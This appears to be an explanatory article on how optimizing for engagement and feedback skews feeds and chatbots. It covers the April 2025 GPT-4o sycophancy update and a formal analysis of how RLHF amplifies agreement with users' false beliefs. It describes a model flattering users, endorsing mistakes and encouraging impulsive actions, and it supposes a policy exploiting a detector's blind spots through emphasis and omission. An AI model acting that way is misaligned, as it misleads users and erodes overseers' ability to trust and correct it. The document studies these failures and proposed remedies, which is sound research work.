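Some of the flatness in these predictions is hard to avoid. Both of Meta's survey models have to score videos that nobody has rated, so they rely heavily on the existing predictions of engagement. Bakhshi and colleagues found that each engagement signal alone is a weak predictor of the survey answers, and a calibrated prediction from weak evidence has to stay close to the average.

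Shao and colleagues try to track user satisfaction more closely without training on survey answers. Their system gives extra weight to pairs of videos on which the behavioral signals conflict, for example because people watch one of the videos to the end but rarely like it. They report that this improved agreement with surveys. The method can't detect a problem when all the signals are wrong in the same direction.

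### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On April 25, 2025, OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, then the main model behind ChatGPT. The new version flattered users, endorsed their doubts, fueled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. Researchers call this behavior sycophancy. OpenAI began to withdraw the update three days later.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the company trains its models on several reward signals at once, with different weights. The update it describes added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT and changed how the model used memory and recent data. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check".

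A new signal can have this effect even if the old one stays the same. Suppose the main signal scores an honest correction 0.5 points above an answer that agrees with the user's mistake, while the thumbs signal scores the agreeing answer 1 point higher. If the thumbs signal makes up a fraction $w$ of the reward, the agreeing answer's lead is

$$w\times1-(1-w)\times0.5=1.5w-0.5$$

The correction still leads by 0.2 points at $w=0.2$, but the agreeing answer leads by 0.1 at $w=0.4$. OpenAI has not published the weights it used or a comparison of models trained with and without the thumbs data, so the role of the thumbs signal is the company's own inference.

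OpenAI had tested the model before release. Its offline evaluations covered mathematics, coding, general chat and personality, and the results generally looked good, but none of the tests used to approve a release tracked sycophancy. OpenAI also ran an A/B test, giving the new version to a small group of users, who seemed to like it. That test measured thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage. A model trained to earn thumbs-up should do well on such a test whether or not its answers are better, so the A/B test wasn't an independent check.

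The only warning came from expert testers, some of whom thought the model's behavior "felt" slightly off. OpenAI released the update anyway because users had responded well, and later called this the wrong decision. In an earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company had blamed too much focus on short-term feedback.

### How optimization amplifies agreement

Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, work out when training on a learned reward makes a model more sycophantic. Take a prompt in which the user states a false belief. Let $A(y)$ be 1 if answer $y$ endorses the belief and 0 if it corrects it. Under the exponential tilt, with the same normalizing constant $Z$ as before, the share of agreeing answers changes by

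$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi_\beta}[A]-\mathbb{E}_{\text{ref}}[A]=\frac{\mathbb{E}_{\text{ref}}\big[A\,e^{r/\beta}\big]}{Z}-\mathbb{E}_{\text{ref}}[A]=\frac{\operatorname{Cov}_{\text{ref}}\big(A,\,e^{r/\beta}\big)}{Z}$$

Sycophancy rises exactly when agreement has a positive covariance with the exponential weight under the starting policy. Let $p$ be the starting probability of agreement, and let $m_1$ and $m_0$ be the averages of $e^{r/\beta}$ over agreeing and correcting answers. The change is then

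$$\frac{p(1-p)\,(m_1-m_0)}{Z}$$

When optimization is weak, this is roughly $p(1-p)/\beta$ times the gap between the two groups' average rewards, so the direction depends on which group scores higher on average. When optimization is strong, a few answers with very high scores can dominate $m_1$ and reverse the direction.

The table shows two examples in which the starting model agrees 20% of the time. In the first, every agreeing answer scores 0.6 and every correction scores 0.4. In the second, every correction scores 0.5. Of the agreeing answers, 90% score 0.3 and the other 10%, perhaps the most charming ones, score 1.0.

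| Reward | β = 0.5 | β = 0.2 | β = 0.1 | β = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement always scores 0.2 higher | 27% | 40% | 65% | 93% |
| Agreement usually scores lower, rarely much higher | 18% | 28% | 79% | 99.8% |

In the second example, agreeing answers have a lower average score (0.37) than corrections, and weak optimization slightly reduces sycophancy, but stronger optimization makes it far worse. Best-of-n shows the same pattern. The charming answers are 2% of all answers, so best-of-10 picks one 18% of the time and best-of-100 does so 87% of the time.

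### Where the reward gap comes from

The researchers trace the gap to the people who compare answers. If the Bradley-Terry formula describes their choices and the reward model fits those choices perfectly, a 55% preference for the agreeing answer produces a reward gap of 0.20, the same as for near ties and in the first example. Most surveys would treat that preference as nearly even, but it is enough to raise agreement from 20% to 65% at β = 0.1.

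The average gap can be negative even when people prefer agreement in most comparisons, because each gap is the log-odds of a preference, and log-odds give strong preferences more weight. Suppose people choose the agreeing answer 60% of the time against 90% of the corrections, but only 1% of the time against the other 10%, which are excellent. They prefer agreement in 54% of all comparisons, yet the average gap is −0.09, so weak optimization would reduce sycophancy.

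Shapira and colleagues tested how often reward models prefer answers that agree with a user's mistake. They added a mistaken suggestion from the user to factual questions, had a model write 64 answers endorsing the mistake and 64 correcting it for each question, and scored all the answers with public reward models. The reward models favored correction on most prompts, but on about 30 to 40% of them, the answers endorsing the mistake scored higher on average. On those prompts, optimization would push a model toward endorsing the mistake.

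The researchers then ran best-of-n with an ordinary model. As $n$ grew, sycophancy rose on the prompts with a positive gap and fell on those with a negative one, as the theory predicts. They had measured the gaps on another model's answers, which makes the test more convincing. A PPO-trained version of the model was also more sycophantic than its starting point, although that comparison alone can't identify the cause.

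None of this evidence comes from GPT-4o, but an untested conjecture in the paper fits that case well. People may prefer answers that match their own beliefs, in which case the bias should be strongest when the person who wrote the prompt also rates the answer. ChatGPT's thumbs buttons collect that kind of rating, while hired annotators usually judge answers to other people's prompts.

### A penalty for agreeing

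The proposed correction subtracts a penalty from every answer that endorses a false belief:

$$r_{\text{corrected}}(y)=r(y)-\lambda A(y),\qquad \lambda=\max\Big\{0,\ \beta\log\frac{m_1}{m_0}\Big\}$$

In the first example, λ is 0.2 at every optimization strength, which cancels the agreeing answers' lead and keeps agreement at 20%. In the second, no penalty is needed at β = 0.5, but λ is 0.09 at β = 0.2 and 0.27 at β = 0.1. A penalty tuned for a short training run could therefore be too small for a long one.

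Shapira and colleagues prove that, among all policies no more sycophantic than the starting model, this correction gives the one closest in KL divergence to the policy that ordinary training would produce. The correction leaves the relative probabilities within each group unchanged. It also leaves the starting model's 20% unchanged, because it only prevents training from increasing that figure.

Knowing when to apply the penalty is difficult. Training would need a detector for false beliefs and answers that endorse them, and a policy could learn to exploit the detector's mistakes, for example by endorsing a belief through emphasis and omission. Computing a separate λ for each prompt would also take too much computation, so the researchers suggest a single value for all prompts with false beliefs. They didn't train a model with the penalty, but they cite a 2024 experiment by Papadatos and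 Freedman in which subtracting a measure of agreement reduced sycophancy in best-of-n sampling. How much helpfulness a minimal penalty would preserve remains untested.

### Would better calibration have helped?

Calibrating a feed's scores to engagement makes each score match the average engagement of posts with that score. It does not constrain $h(s)$, the average true value of posts with score $s$. If the feed chooses posts by score alone, $h(s)$ determines how good the selected posts are.

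Suppose that a feed's scores are perfectly calibrated to engagement, and that users want to see 50% of the posts scored 0.1, 70% of those scored 0.2 and 40% of those scored 0.3. If the feed shows only the top-scoring posts, it gives users what they want 40% of the time. Replacing each score with the share of posts that users want would put the middle group first. This is also calibration, but it needs survey answers as labels.

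The Twitter audit is consistent with this explanation but doesn't prove it, because Milli and colleagues couldn't see Twitter's predictions or check their calibration. Better predictions of engagement seem to produce more engagement. *DrEM* (2026) corrects for noise in predicted behaviors on a short-video platform, where predictions of rare actions such as comments and follows are the least reliable. In a seven-day test, comments rose by 1.4% and follows by 1.2%, compared with 0.4% for long views. All the reported measures were behavioral, so the test can't show whether viewers were more satisfied. Some may have been less satisfied if many of the extra comments were arguments, as Epstein and colleagues suspect of replies on X.

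For chatbots, calibrating the reward model to the same labels would reduce the shift toward agreement but not reverse it. The gap of 0.2 in the first example comes from a perfectly calibrated reward model, which correctly predicts that people will prefer the agreeing answer 55% of the time. A model overfitted to forced choices might have a gap of 1. At β = 0.5, agreement would then rise from 20% to 65%, compared with 27% for the calibrated model. With stronger optimization, the calibrated model would eventually produce the same result.

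Checking the trained chatbot's calibration may not reveal the problem either. Sahoo (2026), in *Calibration Collapse Under Sycophancy Fine-Tuning*, rewarded a model for agreeing with planted wrong answers and found no significant change in its calibration error on ordinary multiple-choice questions. However, the training was brief, and the model had resisted agreeing at first.

In both cases, the useful evidence came from asking a different question. Researchers asked Twitter users what they wanted to see, and OpenAI's testers judged the model's behavior for themselves. OpenAI has since said it will include sycophancy tests in its release process and block a release over behavioral problems even when A/B tests look good.
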